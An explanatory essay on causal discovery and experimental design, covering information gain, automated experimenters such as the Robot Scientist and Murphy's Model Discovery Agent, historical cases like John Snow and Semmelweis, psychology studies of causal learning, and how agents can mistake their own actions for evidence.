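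| Experiment | X → Y → Z | X ← Y → Z | X ← Y ← Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set X | Y and Z respond | nothing responds | nothing responds |
| Set Y | Z responds | X and Z respond | X responds |
| Set Z | nothing responds | nothing responds | X and Y respond |

Setting Y gives a different result under each graph, so a single experiment identifies the true graph. Setting X identifies the first graph if it is the true one, but otherwise leaves two candidates.

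The two experiments can be compared by how much each is expected to reduce entropy. The entropy of a set of hypotheses with probabilities p is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Three equally likely graphs have an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and setting Y removes all of it if the outcomes are free of noise. Setting X removes all of it with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 it leaves two equally likely graphs, which have an entropy of 1 bit. The expected remaining entropy is 0.67 bits, so setting X gains 0.92 bits on average.

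### How many experiments are enough

The three genes are an easy case because the observational data had already ruled out most graphs. In the worst case, every variable has a link to every other and observation reveals no arrows. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first presented in 2005), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines work out how many experiments this case requires. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer, even if it uses each result to choose the next experiment. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of each other, about log₂ N are enough. For 1,000 variables, that means 10 experiments instead of 999.

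The saving comes from testing many pairs at the same time. Take any two variables, A and B. An experiment that randomises A but not B shows whether A directly causes B, because only then do the two stay dependent whatever else one conditions on. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether they have a link, but not its direction. Randomising both reveals nothing about the link. To test eight variables, number them from 0 to 7 in binary and randomise these groups:

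- experiment 1: variables 4, 5, 6 and 7 (first digit 1)
- experiment 2: variables 2, 3, 6 and 7 (second digit 1)
- experiment 3: variables 1, 3, 5 and 7 (third digit 1)

Any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one variable of the pair and not the other. Variable 7 is randomised in every experiment, so arrows into it never show up. Adding a fourth round, with observation only, makes them detectable. Few laboratories can randomise half of their variables at once, but smaller groups help too. With 64 variables and at most eight randomised per experiment, 19 experiments are enough, compared with 63 if each randomises only one.

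Both results assume no hidden common causes, selection bias or feedback loops, as well as faithfulness and independence tests that are always correct. If hidden common causes are possible, more experiments are needed. When A and B might share a hidden cause, their dependence in undisturbed data no longer shows an arrow between them. And if setting A leaves B unchanged, B may still influence A, so B has to be set as well. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂ N joint ones, would then be enough. The factor of two would allow for repeating each joint experiment with the two groups swapped, which tests every pair in both directions.

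The strategy with the fewest experiments may not be the cheapest. Randomising 500 genes together could cost more than suppressing a few of them one at a time, and a few experiments with large samples may cost more than many with small ones. Eberhardt and colleagues therefore treat the minimum number of experiments as a standard for judging practical strategies.

Outside the worst case, the number of experiments needed depends on which link directions observation leaves undecided. In 2012 the statisticians Alain Hauser and Peter Bühlmann defined interventional equivalence classes, which contain the graphs that a given set of experiments cannot distinguish. Two Markov equivalent graphs stay in the same class unless an experiment sets exactly one end of a link that they orient differently. For example, setting X does not separate X ← Y → Z from X ← Y ← Z, because the graphs differ only in the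 link between Y and Z, and the experiment sets neither of those variables. Hauser and Bühlmann later proved that the number of joint experiments required after observation depends on the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another by undirected links. In a chain of a thousand genes with no colliders, the largest such group is a pair, and one experiment that sets every second gene will orient the whole chain.

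### Expected information gain

These counts take no account of noise, or of the fact that some graphs are more plausible than others. Expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, allows for both. It is the average amount by which an experiment's outcome will reduce the entropy of the hypotheses, and one can also calculate it as

gain = H(outcome) − Σ p(m) × H(outcome, if hypothesis m is true)

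The first term is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the part that would remain even if one knew which hypothesis was true. A discriminating experiment has a positive gain. If every hypothesis predicts a 50% chance of each of two results, the outcome is very uncertain but the gain is zero.

Suppose the biologist sets X, and the test for whether the other genes respond is wrong 10% of the time. The first term is then 0.95 bits and the second 0.47, so the gain falls from 0.92 to 0.48. The gain also depends on prior beliefs. If the biologist is already 90% sure of X → Y → Z and divides the rest equally between the other graphs, a noiseless experiment on Y gains 0.57 bits and one on X gains 0.47, so the choice between them hardly matters.

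A less informative experiment can be the better choice if it is cheaper. With equal priors and no noise, suppose that setting Y is the most informative experiment but costs £300, while setting X or Z costs £100. The biologist could set X first and stop if the other genes respond, which happens a third of the time. If they don't respond, she can set Z to decide between the remaining two graphs. The expected cost is £100 + 2/3 × £100 = £167, compared with £300 for setting Y.

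### The Robot Scientist

In *Nature* in 2004, Ross King and colleagues described a system they had built that made such calculations in a real laboratory. Their Robot Scientist studied how yeast makes certain amino acids, using strains that each lacked one gene. If the missing gene encodes an enzyme in the pathway, the strain will grow only when its food supplies a compound that the pathway makes after the blocked step. The program had a logical model of the pathway, but the model did not specify which gene encoded which enzyme. The program listed the possibilities, chose combinations of strain and food that would eliminate the wrong ones at the lowest expected cost, and sent the instructions to a robot.

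King's group found that the Robot Scientist's choices cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Biologists already knew the answers, so the study tested the method rather than producing a discovery.

The group's next system, Adam, worked on open questions. Biologists knew that yeast has certain enzymes but not which genes encode them. Adam looked for yeast genes similar to the genes for those enzymes in other organisms, then tested these candidates by growing mutants. In 2009 King and colleagues reported in *Science* that Adam had confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 such enzymes. They checked some of its conclusions by hand.

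### The Model Discovery Agent

Both robots chose among hypotheses they could derive from a fixed store of biological knowledge. *Model Discovery Agent* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) uses a language model to add new hypotheses when the existing ones fail. Murphy applies the program to ChemBench, a benchmark where the task is to find the equation for the speed of a simulated chemical reaction.

1. Take three measurements with different amounts of the starting substance. Assemble a pool of nine standard equations and up to twelve more that a language model suggests.
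2. Fit the constants in each equation to the measurements and calculate a weight for each equation.
3. Search for the experiment on which the weighted equations disagree most, and run it.
4. Fit and weight the equations again, and check how well the best one matches the data.
5. If its typical error is too large, show the language model the measurements and the errors of the current equations, and ask for six new ones. Then drop the lowest-weighted equations and return to step 3.

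The language model only proposes equations. Ordinary numerical routines calculate everything else, including the weights, which approximate Bayesian probabilities. Each weight is proportional to e^(−BIC/2), where

BIC = n ln(S/n) + c ln n

Here n is the number of measurements, S is the sum of the squared errors and c is the number of constants in the equation. The last term penalises complexity, so with 15 measurements, an extra constant raises an equation's weight only if it reduces S by at least a sixth.

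Calculating the expected information gain exactly would be slow, so Murphy replaces it with a measure of disagreement:

score = Σ p(m) × (prediction of m − average prediction)² / noise variance

Suppose two equations are equally likely, rate = 2C and rate = 20C/(10 + C), where C is a concentration. At C = 0.1 they predict rates of 0.200 and 0.198. At C = 10 they predict 20 and 10. If the noise variance is 1, the score is about a millionth for the first experiment and 25 for the second. The score is only good for ranking experiments, because it has no upper limit, whereas no experiment can yield more than 1 bit about which of two equally likely equations is true. On ChemBench the program also does not divide by the noise variance, although the noise there grows with the reaction rate.

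### How well it works

ChemBench contains 57 simulated reactions, whose speeds depend on up to seven quantities such as temperature and acidity. Murphy ran the program three times on each and counted a run as a pass if the final equation predicted the speed accurately under new conditions. After 25 measurements, the program passed 78.4% of its runs. The main baseline, LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with a standard program for finding equations, passed 15.8%.

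This baseline may be weak when measurements are scarce. Murphy found that it chose badly between equations because it compared some candidates' scores on the training data with others' scores on held-back data. Correcting this reduced its error about ninefold in the affected runs. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested plain language-model agents on the same benchmark and reported accuracies between 64% and 88%. Those figures may not be directly comparable, since the language models and experimental limits could differ.

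Comparisons within Murphy's own system are more informative. On 12 of the reactions, choosing experiments by disagreement reduced the squared prediction error after 15 measurements to about a third of what random experiments gave. Over all 57 reactions, letting the language model add equations to the original nine reduced the error to about 6% of what the nine alone gave, and raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points. All the gain in passes came from the 48 reactions whose true equation was not among the nine. On this benchmark, having the right hypothesis among the candidates seems to matter more than choosing the best experiment.

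The value of an experiment also depends on who will use the result. Murphy gave a language model the program's measurements and asked it to predict new outcomes without an equation. The model's predictions were slightly worse than when it had chosen its own experiments.

GlucoseBench is harder because much of the system is hidden. It simulates 30 patients with type 1 diabetes, and the program receives only noisy glucose and insulin readings. After two initial six-hour episodes, the program chooses four more from a menu of meals and insulin doses, then predicts how the same patient will respond to twelve new combinations. It predicted glucose much better than two standard statistical methods and a language model forecasting directly, but it only matched the statistical methods on insulin, which is easier to predict.

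NeuronBench simulates nerve cells that behave partly at random. Five of its six cells have an unusual feature that ordinary pulses of current may not reveal, while the sixth has a textbook mechanism for comparison. One of the unusual cells, for example, fires far less often if a negative current comes before the test pulse. After two ordinary pulses, the program picks eight more stimuli from a menu of 90. Models that allowed for the randomness predicted new responses far better than models that did not, and both beat direct forecasts by a language model. All versions of Murphy's program learned from the same recorded experiments, so this comparison tests how they drew conclusions from data, not how they chose experiments. A separate test with two candidate mechanisms showed a weakness of any method based on weights. When the noise was strong, the calculation that ignored the cell's randomness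 gave high confidence to the wrong mechanism.

### Prediction or mechanism

All three benchmarks score how well a program predicts the effects of new interventions, not whether it has recovered the true mechanism. Murphy justifies this by arguing that models with different hidden parts can make similar predictions under intervention. In GlucoseBench, the simulated patient has 13 hidden variables, but a model with six may summarise them well enough to answer the questions a doctor would ask.

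This standard is reasonable for choosing insulin doses, but it gives less support to claims about discovering mechanisms. On one ChemBench reaction, the program's equation after 15 measurements was the true equation multiplied by three unnecessary factors, including one for acidity. The equation passed the test, but a chemist who read it as a mechanism would wrongly conclude that acidity affects the reaction. Murphy acknowledges that a limited set of test interventions cannot establish that a causal model is correct.

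The scoring is also a poor match for the program's method of choosing experiments, which aims to find out which model is true. If only predictions matter, an experiment is valuable when it is likely to improve them, and the program need not distinguish between two models that agree on every question of interest. Murphy derives a rule for choosing experiments this way but leaves testing it to future work.

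### Learning how to experiment

Calculations of this kind work poorly at the start, when there are too few data to estimate which experiment would be informative. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?*, use a language model to choose the first experiments. Their system, LeGIT, gives the model the names and descriptions of the variables and asks which are likely to be root causes, since setting a variable that influences many others tends to reveal more. After some rounds, LeGIT asks the model again about variables that still have no links in the estimated graph. From then on, a numerical method chooses the variable whose intervention would change the estimated graph most.

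LeGIT improved on purely numerical methods across four standard test networks, and Li and colleagues report that it even did better than people. But the networks have been public for years and may have been in the language models' training data, so these results are weak evidence of how well LeGIT would work on variables that nobody has described before.

Another approach is to train a program on many simulated experiments until it learns a strategy. In Cooper and Velasquez's system, ACE, a small language model proposes four interventions at each step. The system simulates each one on a copy of its current causal model and carries out the one expected to improve the model most. It then trains the language model to prefer the best of the four proposals to the worst. Comparing proposals is more stable than predicting the size of the improvement, because improvements shrink as the causal model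 gets better, but the proposals can still be ranked.

ACE assumes that the causal graph is known and learns only the equations. On a test with five variables, Cooper and Velasquez report that ACE's error was 70% to 71% lower than that of three simpler strategies with the same number of training episodes. This compares ACE's median over five runs with the other strategies' means, and the reduction is about 55% when means are used for both. More interestingly, ACE learned to concentrate its experiments on the two causes of a collider, whose joint effect is hard to work out without varying both.

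### Hypotheses outside the pool

A method that chooses experiments by comparing hypotheses can choose well only among the hypotheses it holds. The three genes show how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that the truth is a fourth graph, in which a hidden cause U influences both X and Y:

X ← U → Y → Z

This implies the same independences among X, Y and Z as the other three graphs. When the biologist sets Y, Z responds and X does not, as X → Y → Z predicts. That graph now has a probability of 1, so every further experiment has an expected information gain of zero. This includes the one experiment that would show the graph is wrong, which is to set X and find that neither Y nor Z responds. It may therefore be worth spending part of the budget on experiments for which all the hypotheses predict the same outcome.

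Murphy's check on the best model is a partial remedy, since it can reveal that the whole pool is inadequate. But it can only use experiments that the program has run, and the program chooses experiments where its models disagree, not ones where they might all be wrong together. The check also relies on a median error, so a single surprising result may not trigger a search for new models. A model can have a high weight even when every model in the pool is inadequate. For one GlucoseBench patient, a single model had 99.81% of the weight after six episodes, although no model in the pool could have as many hidden variables as the simulator.

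Asking a language model for more hypotheses helps only if it suggests good ones. When Yu and colleagues classified the failures of a plain agent on the chemistry benchmark, the most common was considering too narrow a range of hypotheses. Their system records each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and generates four candidates whenever the agent proposes a new one. On a physics benchmark, the agent kept a belief despite recognising contrary evidence in 9.5% of runs with this system, down from 15.7% without it. The share of runs with too narrow a search fell less, from 16.9% to 14.8%.

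## Whether human scientists reason this way

Programs such as Murphy's choose experiments by comparing what rival hypotheses predict. The fourth premise of the argument that scientific discovery is a search for causes is that human scientists do much the same. This premise can be read descriptively, as saying that the theory of causal inference describes what scientists actually do when they make discoveries, or normatively, as saying that the theory is a standard for judging what they do, whether or not they meet it.

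A study in which people design confounded experiments is evidence against the descriptive reading but not the normative one, just as shop assistants who give the wrong change are not evidence against arithmetic. The normative reading would be weakened if scientists who ignored the theory made better discoveries than those who followed it, or if scientists could get no advice from it about an important part of their work.

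Some supporters of causal inference seem to hold only the normative view. In *Beyond integrative experiment design*, Kummerfeld (2024) urges behavioural scientists to plan their experiments with methods from research on causal discovery. He calls this research "an enormous untapped resource", which suggests that scientists don't already work that way. Glymour once held a similar view. When Gopnik suggested to him in 1989 that children might do something like inference with causal graphs, he replied that the whole point of these systems was to do things that humans couldn't.

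### John Snow and cholera

Cholera killed about 14,000 people in London in 1849 and nearly 11,000 in 1853–54. Most doctors blamed bad air. John Snow, a London doctor, argued in 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing its cause. He thought the cause was a living thing that multiplied in the gut, left the body in the patient's waste, and reached new victims on dirty hands or in drinking water.

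Freedman (1991), in *Statistical Models and Shoe Leather*, presents Snow's work on cholera as a success story for reasoning without experiments. Snow got his hypothesis from the course of the disease, which begins with vomiting and diarrhoea and so seemed to start in the gut. Coleman (2022), in *Methodology of Economics*, mentions another clue, which was that cholera sometimes appeared to pass between people and sometimes did not. This puzzled doctors who blamed the air, but a poison that people swallow could do both, depending on whether it got onto somebody's hands or into a water supply.

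Snow then looked for cases where the two theories predicted different outcomes. Sailors arriving at an infected port from a healthy country breathed the port's air but fell ill only after they had landed or taken on supplies. Workers at a brewery near a contaminated pump in Soho escaped the disease, apparently because they drank beer.

Snow's best evidence came from south London, where two companies had laid pipes down the same streets. In 1849 both took their water from the sewage-filled stretch of the Thames. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company left its intake where it was. When cholera returned in 1854, Snow tried to find out which company supplied each house where somebody had died. Many tenants did not know, because their landlords paid the bill. He could tell the companies' water apart by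 adding silver nitrate, since the Southwark water contained about 40 times as much salt. The table gives the deaths in the first seven weeks.

| Company | Houses | Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |

Snow called this an experiment "on the grandest scale", and it resembled a randomised trial. Owners or occupiers had chosen a company years earlier, when the two were competing for customers, so neighbouring houses often had different suppliers. Snow could see no difference in wealth or occupation between the companies' customers. Most of them had not chosen their supplier and many did not know which it was, so they had little reason to behave differently because of it. The choice of company therefore came close to meeting Woodward's conditions for an intervention on the water. Comparing neighbours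 also separated the two theories, because they breathed the same air.

Coleman points out a flaw in the comparison. Snow knew how many houses each company supplied in total, but not how many in each sub-district, so the table includes places where only one company had pipes. Of the 1,263 deaths among Southwark customers, 738 occurred in sub-districts that Lambeth did not serve. If those places were unhealthier for other reasons, the table exaggerates the effect of the water.

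Snow also compared the deaths of 1854 with those of 1849, which partly answers this objection. Coleman has converted these counts to rates per 10,000 people.

| Sub-districts | 1849 | 1854 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with Southwark water only | 135 | 147 |
| 12 with both companies, less Lambeth water | 128 | 96 |
| 4 with both companies, more Lambeth water | 139 | 47 |

The three groups had similar death rates when all the water was dirty. Later, the rate fell most where the most people had changed to clean water. A permanent difference between the districts could not produce this pattern. Coleman's *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow’s 1854 South London ‘Grand Experiment’* supports Snow's conclusion that water was the main cause of the difference. *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study* replies to two critics who accused Snow of making conceptual mistakes in his later paper,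 and argues that they misread his data.

Causal inference describes the south London comparison very well but explains less about how Snow came to make it. He had believed for five years that cholera spread through water before he went door to door, and without that belief nobody would have had a reason to test a dead person's tap water for salt. Freedman considers Snow's table statistically unremarkable. He thinks it persuades because of the reasoning that came before it, the many lines of evidence that agreed with it, and the "shoe leather" Snow put into collecting the data. The kind of reasoning that produced the hypothesis was unreliable on its own, since Snow also concluded from weak analogies that plague and yellow fever spread through water.

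The table also did not settle what causes cholera. Coleman describes how supporters of the airborne theories accepted that dirty water made cholera worse and added it to their list of contributing causes. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) reports that the official investigators of the 1854 epidemic thought the infection could probably grow in either air or water. Both sides could therefore agree that cleaner water would save lives while disagreeing about the mechanism. Coleman's explanation is that methods for identifying causal effects take the list of possible models as given, whereas scientists revise the list as they go. Snow's theory gained wider acceptance after 1866, when the last epidemic struck only the part of east London that the new sewers had not reached.

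### Experiments on learning causes

Psychologists have run experiments to study how people usually reason, since a single famous case cannot show this. The blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it, lets them control exactly what children see. In one study, block A set off the machine by itself, block B did not, and the two together set it off twice. The machine had worked on two of the three occasions when B was on it. In another condition, B was always alone and also set off the machine two times out of three. Three- and four-year-olds were much more likely to call B a cause in the second condition. They could not have distinguished the two conditions by counting how often B and the music went together, but they could have done so by asking whether B made a difference when A was already there.

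Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues reviewed this work in 2004 and added experiments with puppets. Four-year-olds saw two puppets move together several times. They then watched the experimenter move one puppet by hand while the other stayed still. Most children concluded that the puppet that stayed still had made the other one move in the earlier trials. When the experimenter moved each puppet in turn and neither affected the other, children tended to suggest that something unseen had been moving both. FCI makes the same inference when it detects a hidden common cause.

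Gopnik now counts hundreds of studies with thousands of children, and concludes that children infer causal structure "in precisely the way that Pearl described". That seems too strong, because in these studies an adult chooses the variables, makes sure that nothing else interferes and provides the informative evidence. The studies show that young children can draw the right conclusions from such evidence, which is surprising, but a scientist also has to do the adult's part.

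Adults find noisier problems difficult. In experiments that Mark Steyvers, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues published in 2003, people had to work out who could read whose mind among three aliens. They first watched the aliens' thoughts, then chose one alien, implanted a thought in it and saw whether the others picked it up. There were 18 possible networks, so guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. After watching, 18% chose the right network, and after intervening, 34% did. Expected information gain predicted their choices of alien best when it was calculated over only their favourite network and simpler versions of it, rather than all 18.

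David Lagnado and Steven Sloman asked in 2004 why intervening helps people learn causes. In four experiments, people learned about a chain of three variables either by watching or by setting one of them. Those who intervened chose the right graph more often, but further experiments showed that better information did not explain their advantage. They seem to have relied on timing, assuming that whatever changed after their action was its effect. This rule of thumb is sensible, but it has little to do with cutting the arrows into a variable, and it would mislead anyone studying a disease that takes days to appear.

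People also tend to test a hypothesis by trying to make it work. Anna Coenen, Bob Rehder and Todd Gureckis studied this in 2015 with simulated computer chips. Suppose there are two possible wirings for components X, Y and Z:

- X → Y → Z
- Y ← X → Z

If every connection works, switching on X turns on all three components under both wirings, so it gives 0 bits of information. Switching on Y turns on Z only under the first wiring, so it gives 1 bit. Someone who wants to see a hypothesis confirmed will still prefer X, because it activates every arrow in either diagram. Coenen and colleagues found that people mixed two strategies, discriminating between hypotheses and confirming one. They made discriminating choices more often after seeing the confirming strategy fail, and less often when short of time.

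Memory is another limit. There are 25 causal graphs without loops for three variables, 543 for four and 29,281 for five, and nobody can keep track of the probability of each. Neil Bramley, Lagnado and Maarten Speekenbrink (2015) let people choose a series of interventions on small networks. The successful ones chose as if they were trying to gain as much information as possible, but they forgot much of the earlier evidence and made up for this by staying close to the graph they already believed in. In 2017 Bramley and other colleagues proposed that people hold only one graph in mind and change it locally as evidence comes in. Such a learner can learn a lot, but unlike an ideal reasoner, they may reach a different conclusion if the same evidence arrives in a different order.

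Even the most basic rule of experimental design, changing only one thing at a time, does not come naturally to everyone. Zhe Chen and David Klahr (1999) studied 87 children aged seven to ten. In one task, the children had to find out what makes a ball roll further after it leaves a ramp. They could vary the ramp's steepness, its surface, the length of the run and the type of ball. Many changed several things at once, so they could not tell which had mattered. When an experimenter explained why a fair comparison changes only one thing, the share of fair comparisons rose from about a third to about two thirds. Asking the children to explain their choices, without teaching them the rule, made little difference. The rule is a good standard because following it lets children learn more from their experiments, but these results suggest that people follow it more often after they have been taught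 it.

### Two searches

In 1988 Klahr and Kevin Dunbar gave an account of discovery that includes the search for hypotheses. They asked 20 students to work out what the "repeat" key does on a programmable toy tank. The key takes a number, N, and makes the tank carry out the last N instructions again. Nearly everyone began by assuming that N was the number of repetitions. A student who entered "forward, left, fire, repeat 3" might expect the tank to fire three more times, but it would repeat all three instructions once.

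Klahr and Dunbar describe the task as a search in two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Seven of the students, whom they called theorists, thought of the new role for N by searching their memories, then tested it. The other 13, the experimenters, gave up their old hypothesis without having a new one and tried various programs until they noticed the pattern. They needed about twice as many experiments as the theorists. The theory of causal inference offers a good deal of guidance on which experiment to run when one has several hypotheses, but it does not explain how either group came to see N in a new way.

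Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, extends this picture of discovery as search to science in general. Inferring causal models is only one of the eight component abilities he lists. Others include forming taxonomies, finding numerical laws and working out what things are made of. Langley thinks that each kind of discovery needs its own space of candidates and its own rules of thumb for exploring it. His account fits the periodic table and Kepler's third law better than a theory in which every discovery is a causal graph, but it is also much looser, because almost any problem-solving is a search through some space.

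In 1993, Dunbar studied how students made discoveries using a computer simulation of Jacob and Monod's work on *E. coli*. He taught them about genes that switch other genes on, then asked them to discover how certain genes were controlled. The controlling genes in the simulation worked by inhibition, so no experiment produced the result the students expected. Students who kept looking for a gene that switched the others on failed to discover inhibition, while those who set out to explain the surprising results were more likely to discover it.

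### Scientists in the laboratory

Dunbar also spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States, where he interviewed the scientists and recorded their weekly meetings. He thought that meetings would be better evidence of how scientists reason than their papers or memories. Jonathan Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues published an analysis of such meetings in 2004, in which 223 of 417 results disagreed with the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed the method for 88% of these surprises, for example by suspecting a contaminated sample or the wrong temperature. They usually began to revise their theories only when the surprise recurred.

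This might look like a refusal to accept evidence, but the theory of causal inference can justify it. An unexpected result is a collider, with a false theory and a faulty method as its possible causes:

false theory → unexpected result ← faulty method

Suppose a biologist is 90% sure of a theory, the method fails one time in five, and a surprise is certain if the theory is false or the method fails. The probability of a surprise is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the probability that the theory is true after a surprise is 0.18 / 0.28, or 64%. If a repetition gives the same result, and failures are independent, that probability falls to 0.036 / 0.136, or 26%. So it makes sense to blame the method at first and the theory later. This no longer holds if the same fault could spoil every repetition, which is why changing the method is a better check than repeating the experiment.

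Dunbar found that the scientists put a lot of effort into control conditions to guard against such faults, and that these controls also produced unexpected findings. He also found that the scientists did much of their reasoning together. When one of them explained away a result, colleagues often proposed other explanations, and the group settled on a new experiment. A laboratory may therefore come closer than any of its members to the ideal of comparing rival hypotheses.

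The descriptive reading is about half right. People can often work out causes from suitable evidence, and biologists take great care to rule out rival causes of their results. But most people consider few hypotheses at a time and often look for confirmation, and the theory does not describe how they think of new hypotheses. These findings are less of a problem for the normative reading, because it explains why a confounded comparison is a mistake, but it does not explain where hypotheses come from either. Several philosophers and historians have tried to explain what causal inference leaves out.

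### Kuhn and normal science

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that most research is "normal science". Scientists in a field share a paradigm, a set of admired achievements that shows them which problems are worth solving, which concepts to use and what a good solution looks like. They work to extend the paradigm and improve its fit with observations. They don't try to refute it, and they usually treat a failure as a puzzle that somebody will solve. If the failures become serious enough, the field loses confidence in the paradigm and a rival replaces it.

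Kuhn's account explains why scientists in the same field usually start with the same variables, which a causal model takes as given, and why they can miss what they are not looking for. Kuhn mentions that between 1690 and 1781 astronomers recorded a star at least 17 times in places where Uranus must have been. When William Herschel noticed in 1781 that the object was not an ordinary star, he announced a comet, and astronomers took several months to conclude that it was a planet. No statistical method would have helped while the catalogue had no category for anything but stars.

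But Kuhn says much less about how scientists decide whether X causes Y, and his theory does not compete with causal inference there. A scientist working within a paradigm can still use randomised trials and d-separation. Kuhn's critics also complain that he makes a change of paradigm look like a conversion. Coleman prefers the philosopher Imre Lakatos's criterion, which says that a new theory should replace an old one if it explains the old one's successes and predicts new facts, some of which turn out to be true. By that standard, adding dirty water to the airborne theory of cholera was a poor move, because it accommodated Snow's evidence without predicting anything new.

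### Exploratory experiments

The historian Friedrich Steinle drew attention to experiments that do not test any hypothesis. His main example in *Entering New Fields* (1997) is the work that followed Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery in 1820 that an electric current deflects a compass needle. Nobody had a theory that could explain this. André-Marie Ampère and others moved the needle above, below and beside the wire, and changed whatever else they could, to find out which conditions mattered. Ampère built a device to cancel the effect of the Earth's magnetism and found that the needle then settled at right angles to the wire. To state a general rule for which way it pointed, he had to describe directions in a new way, using the left and right of an imaginary person lying along the current.

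In what Steinle calls exploratory experimentation, experimenters vary many conditions, find out which are indispensable, look for stable rules, and develop the concepts they need to express those rules. He argues that this process is systematic, and that philosophers are therefore wrong to treat everything before a testable theory as guesswork.

Part of this fits causal inference easily, because Ampère was intervening on one variable after another. Expected information gain fits badly, because he had no list of hypotheses to compare. It could still account for his choice of conditions if he started with a very vague hypothesis, that any of them might matter, and each experiment reduced his uncertainty about it. But it doesn't account for his invention of a new way to describe directions. Exploration also has the advantage of including experiments for which every current hypothesis predicts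 the same result, and the three-gene example in the last section showed that this is important.

### Inference to the best explanation

In what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called "abduction", we observe a surprising fact, notice that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and so have a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Many philosophers now defend a stronger principle, which Gilbert Harman in 1965 called inference to the best explanation. It allows us to believe a hypothesis if it would explain the evidence better than any available rival.

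A standard example is Ignaz Semmelweis's work at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. In 1846 childbed fever killed 11.4% of the mothers in one maternity division and less than 3% in the other. Semmelweis rejected overcrowding and bad air as explanations because both divisions had them. In 1847 a student's knife cut his colleague Jakob Kolletschka during an autopsy, and Kolletschka died with symptoms like those of the mothers. According to the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, this led Semmelweis to a new theory, that particles from corpses were entering the women's blood. The doctors and students who examined women in the first division also dissected corpses, but the midwives in the second did not. Semmelweis made the doctors and students wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and by 1848 the death rate in the first division had fallen to about 1.3%.

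Causal inference accounts for the comparison of the two divisions and for the chlorine test, though the test was not randomised and compared one year with another. It does not account for the step from Kolletschka's symptoms to the particles, which depended on an analogy between a colleague's death and the deaths of the mothers. Inference to the best explanation at least shows why the analogy was worth pursuing, since one hypothesis would explain both the similar symptoms and the difference between the divisions.

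The principle is vague about what makes one explanation better than another. If "better" only means making the evidence more probable, the principle adds little to ordinary probability theory. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen also objected that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Semmelweis's first theory, that matter from corpses caused childbed fever, was too narrow in this way. He and his colleagues examined a woman with a festering cancer, washed only in the ordinary way, and then examined twelve other women, eleven of whom died of the fever. No corpse was involved, so he had to widen his theory to include decaying matter from the living.

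## What an automated agent needs in order to reason from its own actions

An agent is a program that chooses actions, sees the results and chooses again. To make discoveries by experiment, it must be able to test and revise its theories, as Semmelweis did. It can also mistakenly treat its own choices as evidence about the world, which few doctors would do. The table lists the main requirements and what goes wrong when an agent does not meet them.

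| The agent must | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| treat its own action as a setting, not as evidence about hidden causes | it becomes surer of a guess just because it acted on it |
| record whatever influenced its choice of action, or choose at random | its own log becomes confounded |
| hold several rival hypotheses | it cannot tell which experiments would be informative |
| work out what each hypothesis predicts | no result can count against any of them |
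| add hypotheses when all the existing ones fit badly | it settles on the least bad of several wrong answers |
| recognise when its data cannot answer a question | it gives a definite answer that rests on a guess |

### Mistaking an action for evidence

Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A program learns from records of many such games, which show only the box the expert opened and the prize inside. The program correctly learns that P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show what can happen when the program starts to play the game itself.

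The program does not know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then learns from its own choice as it would from the expert's, it will be certain that the prize is in the box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. It happens because the prize's location is a confounder in the expert's records:

box opened ← location of prize → contents, and box opened → contents

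The location had no influence on the program's random choice, so the program should calculate the effect of an intervention:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Self-delusion can persist even despite contrary evidence. In a second example, a program imitates an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. At first the program considers all five machines equally likely to be the best. It tries machine 3 and wins nothing.

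- If the program treats its choice as evidence, machine 3 gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 and the other four together get 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.06. The probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%.
- If the program treats its choice as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out. The weights are 0.05 and 0.6, and the probability falls to 8%.

Under the first method, each further loss on machine 3 doubles its odds against any other machine, because choosing it multiplies the odds by six and losing only divides them by three. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The program that treated its choices as evidence got stuck on a wrong machine in two runs, while the one that treated them as interventions ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three.

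Language models can have this problem because they predict each word from the preceding text, including words they wrote themselves. A model may guess at a fact and then continue as though a well-informed author had written the guess. Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm when other observations make the situation clear, and more harm when those observations are ambiguous.

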